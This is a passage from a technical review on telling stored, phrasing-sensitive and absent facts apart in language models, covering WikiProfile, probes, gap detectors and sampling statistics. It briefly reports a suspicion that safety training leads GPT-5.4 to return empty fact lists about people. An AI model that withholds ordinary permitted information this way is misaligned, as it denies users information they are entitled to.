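When Sok and colleagues had the models try different first characters without using the correct answer, accuracy improved little because the models still favored their own wrong start. The cue also worked less well the lower the model had ranked the right first token. It corrected about two-thirds of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. This again suggests that models store facts with varying strength, without a sharp line between stored and missing facts.

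### Whether the source text gives the answer away

WikiProfile's main conclusion depends on the encoding tasks, which deliberately give the model a lot of extra information in a paragraph of about 100 words. A model might infer the answer from that paragraph without having stored the fact. The search for better wordings had a similar problem, because a prompt can add information to the question.

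To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues chose passages that stop before the answer appears and switched thinking off. They also used a language model to discard passages whose ending was easy to guess or allowed several correct answers, which left 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers. For example, the filter's instructions rule out a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz just before asking which country lies beside it, because the name makes Iran easy to guess.

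Another example in the same instructions shows how hard this is to judge. It describes the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens, which fell out of use, was restored and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an event. The answer is the first modern Olympics, and the instructions list the passage as a proper test of knowledge. But a model could get the answer from knowing that Athens held the first modern Olympics, without having learned anything about the stadium.

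The results for small models suggest that most passages do not simply contain the answers. Gemma 3 1B was given the same text and passed at least one encoding task for only 14% of the facts. This is weak evidence about GPT-5, however, because GPT-5 is much better at drawing inferences and has far more knowledge to draw on.

A direct control would run the same two tasks on comparable passages about facts that became public only after the model's training. The model could not have stored these facts, so its success rate would measure how often it can infer the answer from the text alone. Calderon and colleagues' checks do not include this control. If the rate were 10%, most of the encoding result would still hold, but at 60%, many of the supposed recall failures could involve facts the model never stored. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding tasks can also miss facts the model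 has stored.

### The choice of facts and the two rules

The 95–98% encoding rate for the strongest models also reflects which facts are in the benchmark. Calderon and colleagues chose facts from Wikipedia because models were likely to have stored them, and they wanted even small models to have stored some. The rate therefore doesn't estimate how much models store from sources such as company records or local newspapers. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts as relatively prominent and say that the findings may not apply to other sources.

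The rules also make a gap between encoding and knowledge likely. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but knows it only if it passes all four of the others. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, and no help from the source text, would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴), much like the strongest models in the benchmark. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass another, so the rules probably explain less of the gap than this example suggests. Still, the size of the gap alone does not show that recall is harder than reproducing the text.

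Much of the full rule's strictness comes from the reverse questions. GPT-5 directly knew 65% of its encoded facts under this rule, but it passed both direct questions for 83% and the reverse questions for 74%. These figures imply that it failed in both directions on only about 8% of encoded facts, so for most of the facts it could not directly recall, it could still answer reliably in one direction.

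Calderon and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that a model that knows a fact should be able to use it in either direction. Selecting only encoded facts could favour direct questions, because the encoding tasks ask for the same answer, so they also repeated the analysis on all facts, encoded or not. Reverse questions were still harder in open form, and the difference was still much smaller or absent in multiple choice. The same held when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

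These checks support the difference between directions, but they do not measure how much the source text helps. Comparing the contextual question with the first direct question would be fairer, because the two have the same answer and nearly the same wording, and differ mainly in whether the model is given the paragraph. Counting the facts that a model gets right on only one of them would show the paragraph's effect without involving the uneven rules or the reverse questions.

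## How to show that knowledge is absent

A fact is absent only if no equivalent prompt brings it out, and nobody can try every prompt. Even a fact in SliCK's Unknown class, which fails 170 attempts, may be one that the model gives on rare occasions. Researchers can instead estimate how likely a fact is to be absent once every test has failed to bring it out:

P(absent | all tests fail) = a(1 − g) / (a(1 − g) + (1 − a)m)

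Here a is the share of a benchmark's facts that the model lacks, g is the chance that an absent fact passes at least one test (through a lucky guess or a hint), and m is the chance that a stored fact fails every test. If a is 30%, g is 5% and m is 20%, a fact that fails every test has a 67% chance of being absent, so about a third of the apparent gaps are stored facts. Cutting m to 5% raises that chance to 89%, while raising g to 20% instead lowers it only to 63%. The estimate depends mostly on m, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

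### Facts that a model cannot have learned

To measure g, researchers can run their tests on facts that are certain to be absent. Yin, Huang and Wan (2023), in *ALCUNA*, created 3,554 organisms that don't exist, with 84,351 questions about them. They based each one on a real species in the Encyclopedia of Life, an online database. The new organism keeps some of its parent's properties, loses or changes others, and takes a few from related species. Its name also combines real names. The "Alcuna", from alpaca and vicuna, has the alpaca's diet but a different body mass.

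For ALCUNA, Yin, Huang and Wan wanted facts that would be new to every model and stay new for a long time. Recent news is new to existing models, but someone has to keep collecting it, and nobody knows how soon it will enter the training data. ALCUNA's invented organisms only partly solve this problem, because the benchmark has been public since 2023 and later models may have trained on it.

ALCUNA's tests put the invented facts in the prompt and ask the model to reason about them. To use ALCUNA as a control for closed-book questions, researchers have to leave those facts out. Some answers are still easy to guess. For example, a model could name the right diet because "Alcuna" resembles "alpaca".

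Asking about invented subjects also shows how readily a model makes up facts. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked three models for everything they knew about 100 things that do not exist, such as the Valdora Strait. GPT-5.4 made 213 claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91. One of the 100, the iPhone 19 Pro, may later become a real product.

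Events after a model's training cutoff are a more realistic control, both for searched prompts and for WikiProfile's encoding tasks, because they are true and concern ordinary subjects. But a model may correctly predict a scheduled event that took place after its cutoff. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* reports that Llama 2, whose training data ran to 2022, tended to answer from earlier years such as 2019, so facts from just before the cutoff may also be absent.

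Questions that nobody can answer are less useful because they have no correct answer to recall, so neither a reply nor a refusal is evidence about missing facts. The survey's examples include ambiguous questions, which models often answer arbitrarily, and controversial ones, on which they may favour one side. Such questions test whether a model detects the problem, which it might do from the wording alone.

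These controls help calibrate a method, but they don't find gaps in ordinary knowledge. A model's ignorance of the Alcuna's body mass is no evidence about whether it knows Conti's birthplace. Controls made only of absent facts also can't measure m, because they contain no stored facts for a test to miss. If the invented names are unfamiliar, the measured g may also be too low for ordinary facts. A model that knows a lot about Manchester bands can make a good guess at the Boardwalk question even if it never learned the answer.

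### What a model saw in training

A model lacks a fact if its training text never stated it and the model cannot infer it from other facts. Showing this would be the most direct evidence of absence, but researchers seldom can, partly because the developers of leading models don't publish their training data. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of both outputs and internal states for rarely checking their conclusions against the models' training data.

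The reverse inference fails, because a model can see a fact and not retain it. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the two cases mathematically. They imagine N questions, each with an answer drawn at random from K possibilities, so that no answer can be inferred from another. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions and has B bits of memory. Its average error rate over all N questions, E, cannot fall below a limit:

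E ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term covers the facts the learner never saw, on which it can only guess. The first covers the facts it did see. δ*(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits of memory per fact, and equals the value of D that solves:

r = log₂K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1), where h(D) = −D log₂D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes log₂10, or about 3.32, bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. A learner with the same memory that sees 500 facts must get at least 65% of them wrong. If it sees 5,000, it must get at least 83% wrong, which is not much better than the 90% expected from guessing.

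Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. They made up random names, gave each a random digit from 0 to 9, and fine-tuned open models on the pairs. They trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. The table gives the error rates for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Facts taught | Taught facts, direct question | Taught facts, paraphrased question | Facts never taught |
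|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| 2,048 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 90.1% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 89.7% |
| 28,672 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 90.2% |

When taught 8,192 facts, the model made 24 percentage points more errors on paraphrased questions than on direct ones. It must therefore have got at least 24% of the facts right when asked directly but wrong when the question was paraphrased. This is good evidence that weak storage can make knowledge phrasing-sensitive. When taught 28,672 facts, the model was wrong about them almost as often as about facts it had never seen, so its answers alone would hardly show which facts it had been taught. Allowing for lucky guesses, it still knew about 6% of the taught facts when asked directly and 2% when asked in other words.

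For Qwen3-8B with 8,192 facts, the error rate on direct questions fell from 70.4% to 10.5% when the adapter was 16 times as large. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of limited memory, though they treat adapter size as only a rough stand-in for memory. However, the 28,672 random digits in these facts amount to only about 12 kilobytes, while even a small adapter takes up several megabytes. Short training or interference between the facts may explain the failures better than limited memory. Ordinary training text also differs greatly from random digits, because its facts recur and support each other.

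Where the training data is secret, researchers can at least estimate how often a topic appears in it. The May 2026 study *Predictable Confabulations* asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automatic system checked 8,913 references, and each received a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best-fitting curve was:

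quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the curve gives a quality of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Model size accounted for 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency for a further 18%. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

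A curve like this can help estimate a, the share of facts a model lacks, for a given topic and model size, although stored facts that the model fails to recall also count as missing. It cannot show whether a particular fact is absent, and models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23. The number of published works is only a proxy for how often the training text covered a topic, and model size and training quality tend to rise together with each model generation.

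### Answers that rank first but never appear

A model's internal states can reveal stored facts that don't appear in its outputs. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues defined knowledge in *Inside-Out* as the share of pairs in which a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. This definition works with any scoring method, so they could compare external and internal scores. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of calling it correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal state after reading a question and an answer. If the probe ranks answers better than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

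The tests covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The probe beat the best external score for all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma scored the candidate answers.

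| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | Near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | Near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

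Gemma would usually answer BMW and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The probe still ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, so a test based on sampling would have classed all these facts as absent. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the sampled candidates. The probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. The share of all questions was 7.2% when the count also required the probability of generating the answer to be below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. On the questions about spouses, the models gave more than 200 different answers per question on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. Luck matters more for questions with only a handful of candidates, like the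 Volvo one.

Gekhman and colleagues showed that even 1,000 samples from one prompt can miss facts a model has stored. They used only one wording per fact, so another wording might have produced some of the missing answers.

One objection is that the probe may supply the information itself, because training might teach it the facts or general patterns that make some answers look right. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no person asked about in one set was an answer in the other. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each, so that it had to distinguish between answers to the same question and not just between easy and hard questions.

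These precautions make it unlikely that the probe learned the test facts, but it may still have picked up general patterns. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten surface features of an answer could predict its correctness on new data at least as well as a probe. In a separate test, models judged whether candidate answers were valid. The difference between their scores for "yes" and "no" already ranked the answers well. A probe improved the ranking score, which has a maximum of 1, by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' main error was a misplaced cutoff between "yes" and "no", which adjusting a single number corrected.

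The yes-or-no result is less of a problem for *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues had already found that the probe outperformed a similar judgement. The surface features are a more serious concern. A useful control would rank the same answers by those features alone. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicts one model's correctness from a different model's internal states, which could serve as another control. If the second model's states worked equally well, the probe might be detecting features of the text rather than the first model's memory. The second model would have to lack the facts, though, or its own knowledge could produce the same result.

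A failed probe is poor evidence of absence, because a different probe might succeed. Gekhman and colleagues claim only that hidden knowledge exists, which one successful probe is enough to show. Probes can also depend on phrasing. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that internal signs of whether a statement is true become less reliable after superficial changes to the input. Internal tests can therefore lower m by moving facts out of the absent class, as WikiProfile's encoding test does, but they cannot confirm that the remaining facts are absent.

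### Refusals and gap detectors

A model that answers "I don't know" gives its own estimate of what it knows, and that estimate depends on its training and instructions. Epoch AI nearly eliminated refusals with one added instruction, which changed nothing in the models' parameters. Researchers have therefore built methods that look for gaps in less direct ways. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested six of them on multiple-choice questions. Each method flags a question as a gap when it finds one of these signs:

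- Token probability: the model's answer has a probability below a threshold.
- Stated confidence: the model rates its confidence below a threshold.
- Internal states: a trained classifier predicts that the model does not know.
- None of the above: the model picks this option when it is added to the list.
- Self-check: the model calls its own answer wrong when asked to reassess it.
- More information: the model reports that it needs more information.

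Zhao and colleagues then added spaces or typos, shuffled the options, or put one solved example before the question. None of these changes affects what a model has stored, so a reliable method should flag the same questions. If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of questions flagged under two prompts, their overlap is:

|R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|

The overlap is the number of questions flagged under both prompts, divided by the number flagged under at least one. If a method flags 100 questions under each prompt and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The table shows the overlap with the original prompt for Mistral 7B on 1,000 MMLU questions.

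| Method | Added spaces | Typos | Shuffled options | One solved example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 64% | 55% | 28% | 95% |
| Stated confidence | 76% | 76% | 61% | 47% |
| Internal states | 76% | 75% | 76% | 38% |
| None of the above | 25% | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| Self-check | 67% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| More information | 62% | 60% | 47% | 2% |

Extra spaces alone changed 24% of the flagged set even for the two steadiest methods, stated confidence and internal states. The low figures for "none of the above" are easy to miss because 93% of its verdicts stayed the same after spaces were added, mostly on questions it never flagged. The two figures imply that it flagged only about 23 questions under both prompts and another 70 under just one. The 2% for "more information" is probably because Mistral copied the solved example, in which a model replied that it needed no more information.

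The usual measure of these methods is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that the method finds. It does not show such changes, because a method can flag different questions and keep the same score, just as accuracy can stay the same under different wordings. For the self-check, the F1 score was 0.50 with the original prompt and 0.50 on average with added spaces, typos or shuffled options.

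The methods also often disagree. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense about everyday situations, stated confidence and "none of the above" agreed on only 7% of the questions for Mistral. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to large differences in how many questions each method flags. Badly tuned thresholds can cause such differences, and some were as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.98. When the researchers replaced these extreme thresholds with 0.5, stated confidence became much more consistent on HellaSwag. With shuffled options, a score that combines the overlap of the flagged and unflagged questions rose from 0.05 to 0.48. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Llama 3 family, "none of the above" was more consistent at 3 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

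Some of the changed verdicts may be correct, because a model's knowledge may be sensitive to the prompt. When the options were shuffled, Mistral gave the same answer to only 53–73% of the questions that a method counted as known both before and after the change. This explanation is weaker for added spaces, which left 88–99% of those answers the same. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, which always show the correct answer, so the methods might behave differently on open-ended ones. Still, a typo can remove a refusal or a flag, so either one is at most a reason to test a fact further.

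### Omissions from a free list

With free listing, researchers don't have to choose questions. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski give a model the name of a person, place or other subject and ask it to list all the facts it can about that subject as short statements. They compare the list with statements extracted from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. A correct statement is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, because the prompt contains little more than a name.

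One benchmark has 10,000 subjects, and 20 models were tested on a sample of 500. No model covered more than 35% of the reference statements. GPT-5.4 covered 26%, although the sources supported 84% of what it listed. GPT-5.4 may still know some of the other 74%, because the prompt suggests that a model may know only 5 or 10 facts about a less popular subject, while the reference collection has about 110 statements per subject. A model that follows this suggestion will leave out most of the reference statements even if it knows them all.

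The same model can also list more facts when its settings or prompt change. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects when set to think briefly, but for 15 when set to think at length. Its coverage rose from 17% to 31%, with no change in its parameters. Asking GPT-5.4 for longer lists raised its coverage from 21% to 27%.

Models seem to leave out some facts that they have stored. In a separate test with 100 subjects in each of ten categories, GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of the 100 people, but for at most 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made the model less likely to give facts about people. Coverage also varies between model versions in ways that differences in stored knowledge are unlikely to explain. GPT-5.2 covered only 13.5% of the reference statements in a test of OpenAI's models, even though it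 encoded 92% of the facts in WikiProfile. The two benchmarks use different facts, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The grader also counted some facts as omitted when the lists included them, because it sometimes required almost the same words as the reference. Its decisions about whether a list covered a statement matched people's in only 75 of 100 cases. To find out whether an omitted fact is absent, researchers would have to ask for it directly, in several wordings. If GPT-5.4 could answer questions about the 32 people, its empty lists would reflect a tendency to avoid discussing people. The facts would be more likely to be absent if it failed those questions too, though the same tendency might also affect its direct answers.

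## Design choices for a benchmark that separates the three kinds

A benchmark can put a fact in the wrong class because of a badly chosen question, a careless rewording, too few samples or an overly strict grader, and the scores alone seldom reveal the mistake. WikiProfile is useful for studying these choices because Calderon and colleagues recorded how many facts each construction step removed and tested several of their design decisions.

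### Choosing the facts

Each fact needs a single correct answer that does not change over time. If a question has two valid answers and the benchmark lists only one, a model that gives one answer to one wording and the other to another looks inconsistent, even though both answers are right. WikiProfile's question about iPhone 11 sales asks for the total as of March 2022, so later sales cannot make the reference answer wrong.

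The answer should also be hard to guess, so that a model cannot pass without having learned the fact. The instructions for selecting WikiProfile's facts give the example of Airlink, an airline based in Johannesburg. "South Africa" would be a poor answer to ask for, because a model could guess it from the city's name.

Builders should not choose facts because particular models miss them. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric chose facts this way to keep their tests hard. Suppose a model lacks 100 of 1,000 facts and answers questions about the other 900 correctly 90% of the time. If the builder keeps only the questions the model misses on one try, about 190 remain, of which 100 concern absent facts. The share of absent facts has risen from 10% to 53% with no change in the model. On a second try, the model would get about 81 of the 90 stored facts right. If the second try used a new wording, the builder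 could mistake these new correct answers for sensitivity to phrasing.

### From 5,000 candidates to 2,150 facts

Calderon and colleagues filtered out passages with guessable endings, then drew 5,000 candidate facts from the rest, balanced by topic and type of answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised the questions. To check each question, the model answered it using Google Search, and the question failed if the reply asked for clarification or gave several answers. If any question about a fact failed, the researchers dropped the fact.

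| Step | Share removed | Facts left |
|---|---|---|
| Make the direct question specific | 0.9% | 4,955 |
| Check the direct question by search | 10.6% | About 4,430 |
| Write and revise the reverse question | 2.2%, then 3.6% | About 4,180 |
| Check that the two questions form a valid, non-trivial pair | 31.5% | About 2,860 |
| Check the reverse question by search | 13.1% | About 2,490 |
| Check the everyday wordings and the contextual question by search | 5.5% | 2,357 |
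| Remove long questions and short source texts | 7% | About 2,200 |
| Review by hand | Under 2% | 2,150 |

Reverse questions caused about two-thirds of the losses. Many ordinary facts have no good reverse question, since a question like "Who was born in Florence?" has thousands of correct answers. Other facts need an extra detail, so a question asking which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival has to name the director, Paola Cortellesi. A benchmark that tests only rewording could leave out the reverse questions and keep many more facts.

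Dropping whole facts ensures that every task covers the same facts, so a gap between two tasks cannot come from one set of facts being harder than another. But it also limits the sample to facts with one answer that a search can confirm and a subject that the answer helps to identify. These facts are probably better documented than the dropped ones, which would make them easier to store, though the filters against guessing have the opposite effect. The published profiles therefore describe this filtered set, not Wikipedia as a whole. Researchers could measure the filtering's effect by testing some of the roughly 2,300 dropped facts whose direct questions had already passed the search check.

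The final review was also selective, because Calderon and colleagues read a fact's questions only if four strong models all failed at least one of them. They removed 43 (18%) of the 237 facts flagged this way. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three errors. Checking failures finds faulty questions efficiently but misses those that models answer "correctly", such as questions with an obvious answer, so the review removed errors that lowered these models' scores but left any that raised them.

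Dutta and colleagues used a stricter check in their study of pressure from users. Two of them audited all 690 items from their main experiments without seeing the models' answers, and only 457 passed. Their items came from older question sets with machine-written additions, so WikiProfile's failure rate may differ. A blind audit of a random sample of its items would provide an estimate.

### Writing and checking the wordings

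*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate the language of second-language learners, treats a paraphrase that changes what the test measures, for instance by adding a criterion, as a different instrument and not just a different prompt. This rule also suits factual questions.

WikiProfile's search check establishes that each question has one answer, but it does not compare the wordings with each other. Faghih and colleagues applied a two-way implication test to their paraphrases. This test does compare wordings, so it can catch added clues like the one in the woad prompt.

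Checking that paraphrases are equivalent matters most for the items a model fails. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests whether small models recognise alternative names for household objects. It puts each name into five templates, including a direct question, a sentence to complete and a choice from a list, and counts the knowledge as missing only if the model fails all five. People had judged every failed name equivalent to the usual one, so bad synonyms do not explain the failures. Using five templates avoids counting a failure on one awkward format as ignorance, but it also mixes recognition with recall, because a model may pass only when it sees the answer in a list.

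The builder should fix and publish the number of wordings, since adding wordings can only shrink the stable and absent classes. Hua and colleagues found that the spread of scores on ARC-Challenge was about the same with 12 templates as with more than 100. Twelve templates may therefore be enough to measure how much a total score varies, but the number of questions a model gets right under every template could still fall as more are added.

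### Open questions and multiple choice

Besides the separate tests described earlier, *Knowing but Not Saying* tests the same facts with both open and multiple-choice questions. Specialist training again lowered accuracy on the open questions, by about 19 percentage points, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. Multiple-choice questions alone would have missed the loss, and open questions alone would have suggested that the model no longer held facts it could still recognise.

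Separating the three classes therefore requires open questions, with multiple choice as a separate measure, as in WikiProfile. WikiProfile also collects eight replies to each multiple-choice question and puts the correct option in each of the four positions twice, so that a preference for one position cannot decide the result.

### Eight samples and a majority rule

WikiProfile's rule, a majority of eight replies, can misjudge a fact that a model gets right only slightly more than half the time. Suppose a model answers a fact correctly 60% of the time under each of four equivalent wordings. Its accuracy does not depend on the wording at all, and with a threshold of one half the fact is stable by definition. To pass one wording, the model needs at least five correct replies out of eight:

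P(pass) = Σ C(8, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁸⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 8 = 0.279 + 0.209 + 0.090 + 0.017 = 0.594

C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of eight. The model has about a 12% chance (0.594⁴) of passing all four wordings and about a 3% chance (0.406⁴) of failing all four. In the other 85% of cases, it passes some wordings and fails others, so noise alone makes the fact look phrasing-sensitive.

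| Chance of a correct reply, same for every wording | Passes one wording | Passes all four | Fails all four | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17% | 0.1% | 47% | 53% |
| 50% | 36% | 2% | 16% | 82% |
| 60% | 59% | 12% | 3% | 85% |
| 70% | 81% | 42% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 80% | 94% | 79% | Near 0 | 21% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 98% | Near 0 | 2% |

Eight samples are enough for a fact the model nearly always gets right, but not for one near the threshold. An even number of samples makes this slightly worse, because a four-four tie counts as a failure. With seven samples, a fact the model gets right 60% of the time would pass one wording 71% of the time and all four wordings 25% of the time.

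### Why a narrow interval on the total does not help

Calderon and colleagues chose eight samples after resampling the replies 1,000 times and recalculating the share of facts that passed a task. The 90% interval for that share was less than one percentage point wide, because errors about individual facts largely cancel out across 2,150 facts. But for a single fact with five correct replies out of eight, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 24% to 91%.

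The total can also be consistent across runs and still be wrong. If a model answered all 2,150 facts correctly 60% of the time under each of four wordings, the share that passed all four would land between about 11% and 14% on nearly every run. The benchmark would class most of the facts as phrasing-sensitive each time, although none of them is. Adding more facts would narrow that range without correcting the error.

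In a large retest, labels for single facts were least reliable in the middle category, as the calculation predicts. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, labelled 791,060 facts drawn from Arabic Wikipedia by sampling eight replies from each of five open models. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the replies were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. They then drew new replies from one model, Gemma 4 12B, for 5,004 of the facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the unknown facts, 93.3% of the known ones and 59.6% of the weak ones.

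WikiProfile's interval also leaves out the effect of which facts the builder chose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from different replies to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Resampling replies measures only prediction noise. If 60% of WikiProfile's facts passed a task, another 2,150 facts of the same kind could give a pass rate about two percentage points higher or lower.

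### More samples, an undecided class or a statistical model

Drawing more samples reduces the error. For the 60% fact, the chance of passing all four wordings rises from 12% with eight samples to 49% with 32 and 90% with 100. But doing this for every fact is expensive. Profiling a frontier model on WikiProfile costs about $500 and takes 344,000 replies (2,150 facts, ten tasks and eight samples, with and without thinking). At the same price per reply, 100 samples would cost about $6,250. If only a fifth of the facts were close enough to the threshold to need 100 samples, the cost would be about $1,650.

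*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that decides during a test where more samples are needed and stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned replies while changing the overall score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the program treats the interval around the estimate as five times as wide, so that it does not stop before a rare success appears. This rule would also suit a test for absent knowledge.

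Sorting facts needs a different stopping rule because an estimate only has to be clearly above or below the threshold, not precise. At the program's default settings (a 97% interval five points wide), a fact with a rate of 60% would need about 1,800 samples, but about 110 are enough to separate 60% from 50%. Checking after every reply makes it more likely that sampling stops on a chance result, so the rule should correct for repeated checks.

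Aijaz and colleagues propose another way to save replies, which is to take one sample per fact, treat a wrong answer as a sign that the fact is unknown, and sample only the remaining facts further. This would cut the number of replies by a factor of two to three for models that use thinking, and by up to 5.6 for Gemma 4 12B. The method works well for these models because they lacked most of the facts. But 3% to 9% of the facts marked unknown after one sample had a different label after eight, and these occasionally recalled facts are among the most important to find in a study of phrasing.

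An undecided class lets a benchmark avoid labeling a wording on weak evidence. Suppose a wording passes with seven or eight correct replies out of eight, fails with none or one, and is otherwise undecided, and a fact counts as phrasing-sensitive only if at least one wording passes and at least one fails. A fact that the model gets right 60% of the time under every wording is then labeled phrasing-sensitive about 1% of the time, compared with 85% without the undecided class. A fact that the model gets right 95% of the time under two wordings and 5% under the other two is still labeled phrasing-sensitive 99% of the time. However, if those rates were 80% and 40%, the rule would detect the difference only about 15% of the time.

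A statistical model can use the same replies more fully. For fact i and wording j, it might take this form:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + fᵢ + wⱼ + sᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance of a correct reply and μ is the average level. The term fᵢ is higher for facts the language model answers correctly more often, wⱼ is higher for types of wording that make all facts easier to answer, and sᵢⱼ is the effect of a wording on one particular fact. The spread of sᵢⱼ measures how much knowledge depends on phrasing. The statistical model allows for chance variation in replies when pᵢⱼ is, say, 0.6, so that variation is not counted as an effect of wording. It can also be used to estimate the probability that a fact is above the threshold under every wording tested.

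NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models and shows how they separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On the table-reading task, their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent than on the other, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

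These statistical models require more assumptions than a simple average, as NIST acknowledges. They usually assume that the effects follow a bell curve. If a language model knows most facts almost perfectly and does not know the rest at all, that assumption fails and the estimates for individual facts may be misleading.

The best design for an average score is a poor design for sorting facts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses a similar model to divide a fixed budget between questions, prompts and repeated replies. In simplified form, with N facts, V wordings shared by all facts and R replies to each, the variance of the average score is:

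σ²_f/N + σ²_w/V + σ²_s/(NV) + σ²_r/(NVR)

The four variances come from facts, wordings, fact-specific effects of wording, and repeated replies. Adding facts shrinks all of them except the variance from wordings, so a benchmark with only one wording keeps that error no matter how many facts it includes. On MMLU, most of the variance came from the questions, and the best plan was to add questions first, then prompts, with few repeated replies. A builder who wants to classify each fact should instead accept fewer facts and collect more replies about each.

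### The threshold

Calderon and colleagues set the threshold at one half, above which a correct reply is more likely than an incorrect one, and repeated the analysis with five other values up to 0.99. The sizes of the profiles changed, but the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and at every threshold, more than 10% of the facts were ones they could recall only with thinking.

With eight gradable replies, a threshold of 0.99 means all eight must be correct. A model that is right 90% of the time would pass one wording 43% of the time and four wordings only 3% of the time. A strict threshold therefore needs many more samples, or facts the model recalls fairly dependably will look unstable.

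The right threshold depends on the purpose. A study of what a model usually answers can use 50%, while a medical reference tool might need 95%. Builders should choose the threshold before they see the results and publish the individual replies, so that others can apply a different one.

### Graders, partial answers and refusals

In WikiProfile, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, graded the replies and was one of the models tested. Calderon and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 regrade 4,160 of the replies, and the two graders agreed on 98.2%. Most disagreements were over replies that Gemini had graded as partial or unclassifiable. High agreement makes favouritism by one grader unlikely, but it cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

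The majority rule protects against occasional grading mistakes, but not against repeated ones. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct replies at random, a model that is always right will almost never fail a question. But if the grader rejects "Kasur" for "Kasur District", one of the cases on which the two graders differed, it may reject all eight replies. If one wording prompts the short name and another the full one, the fact will look phrasing-sensitive.

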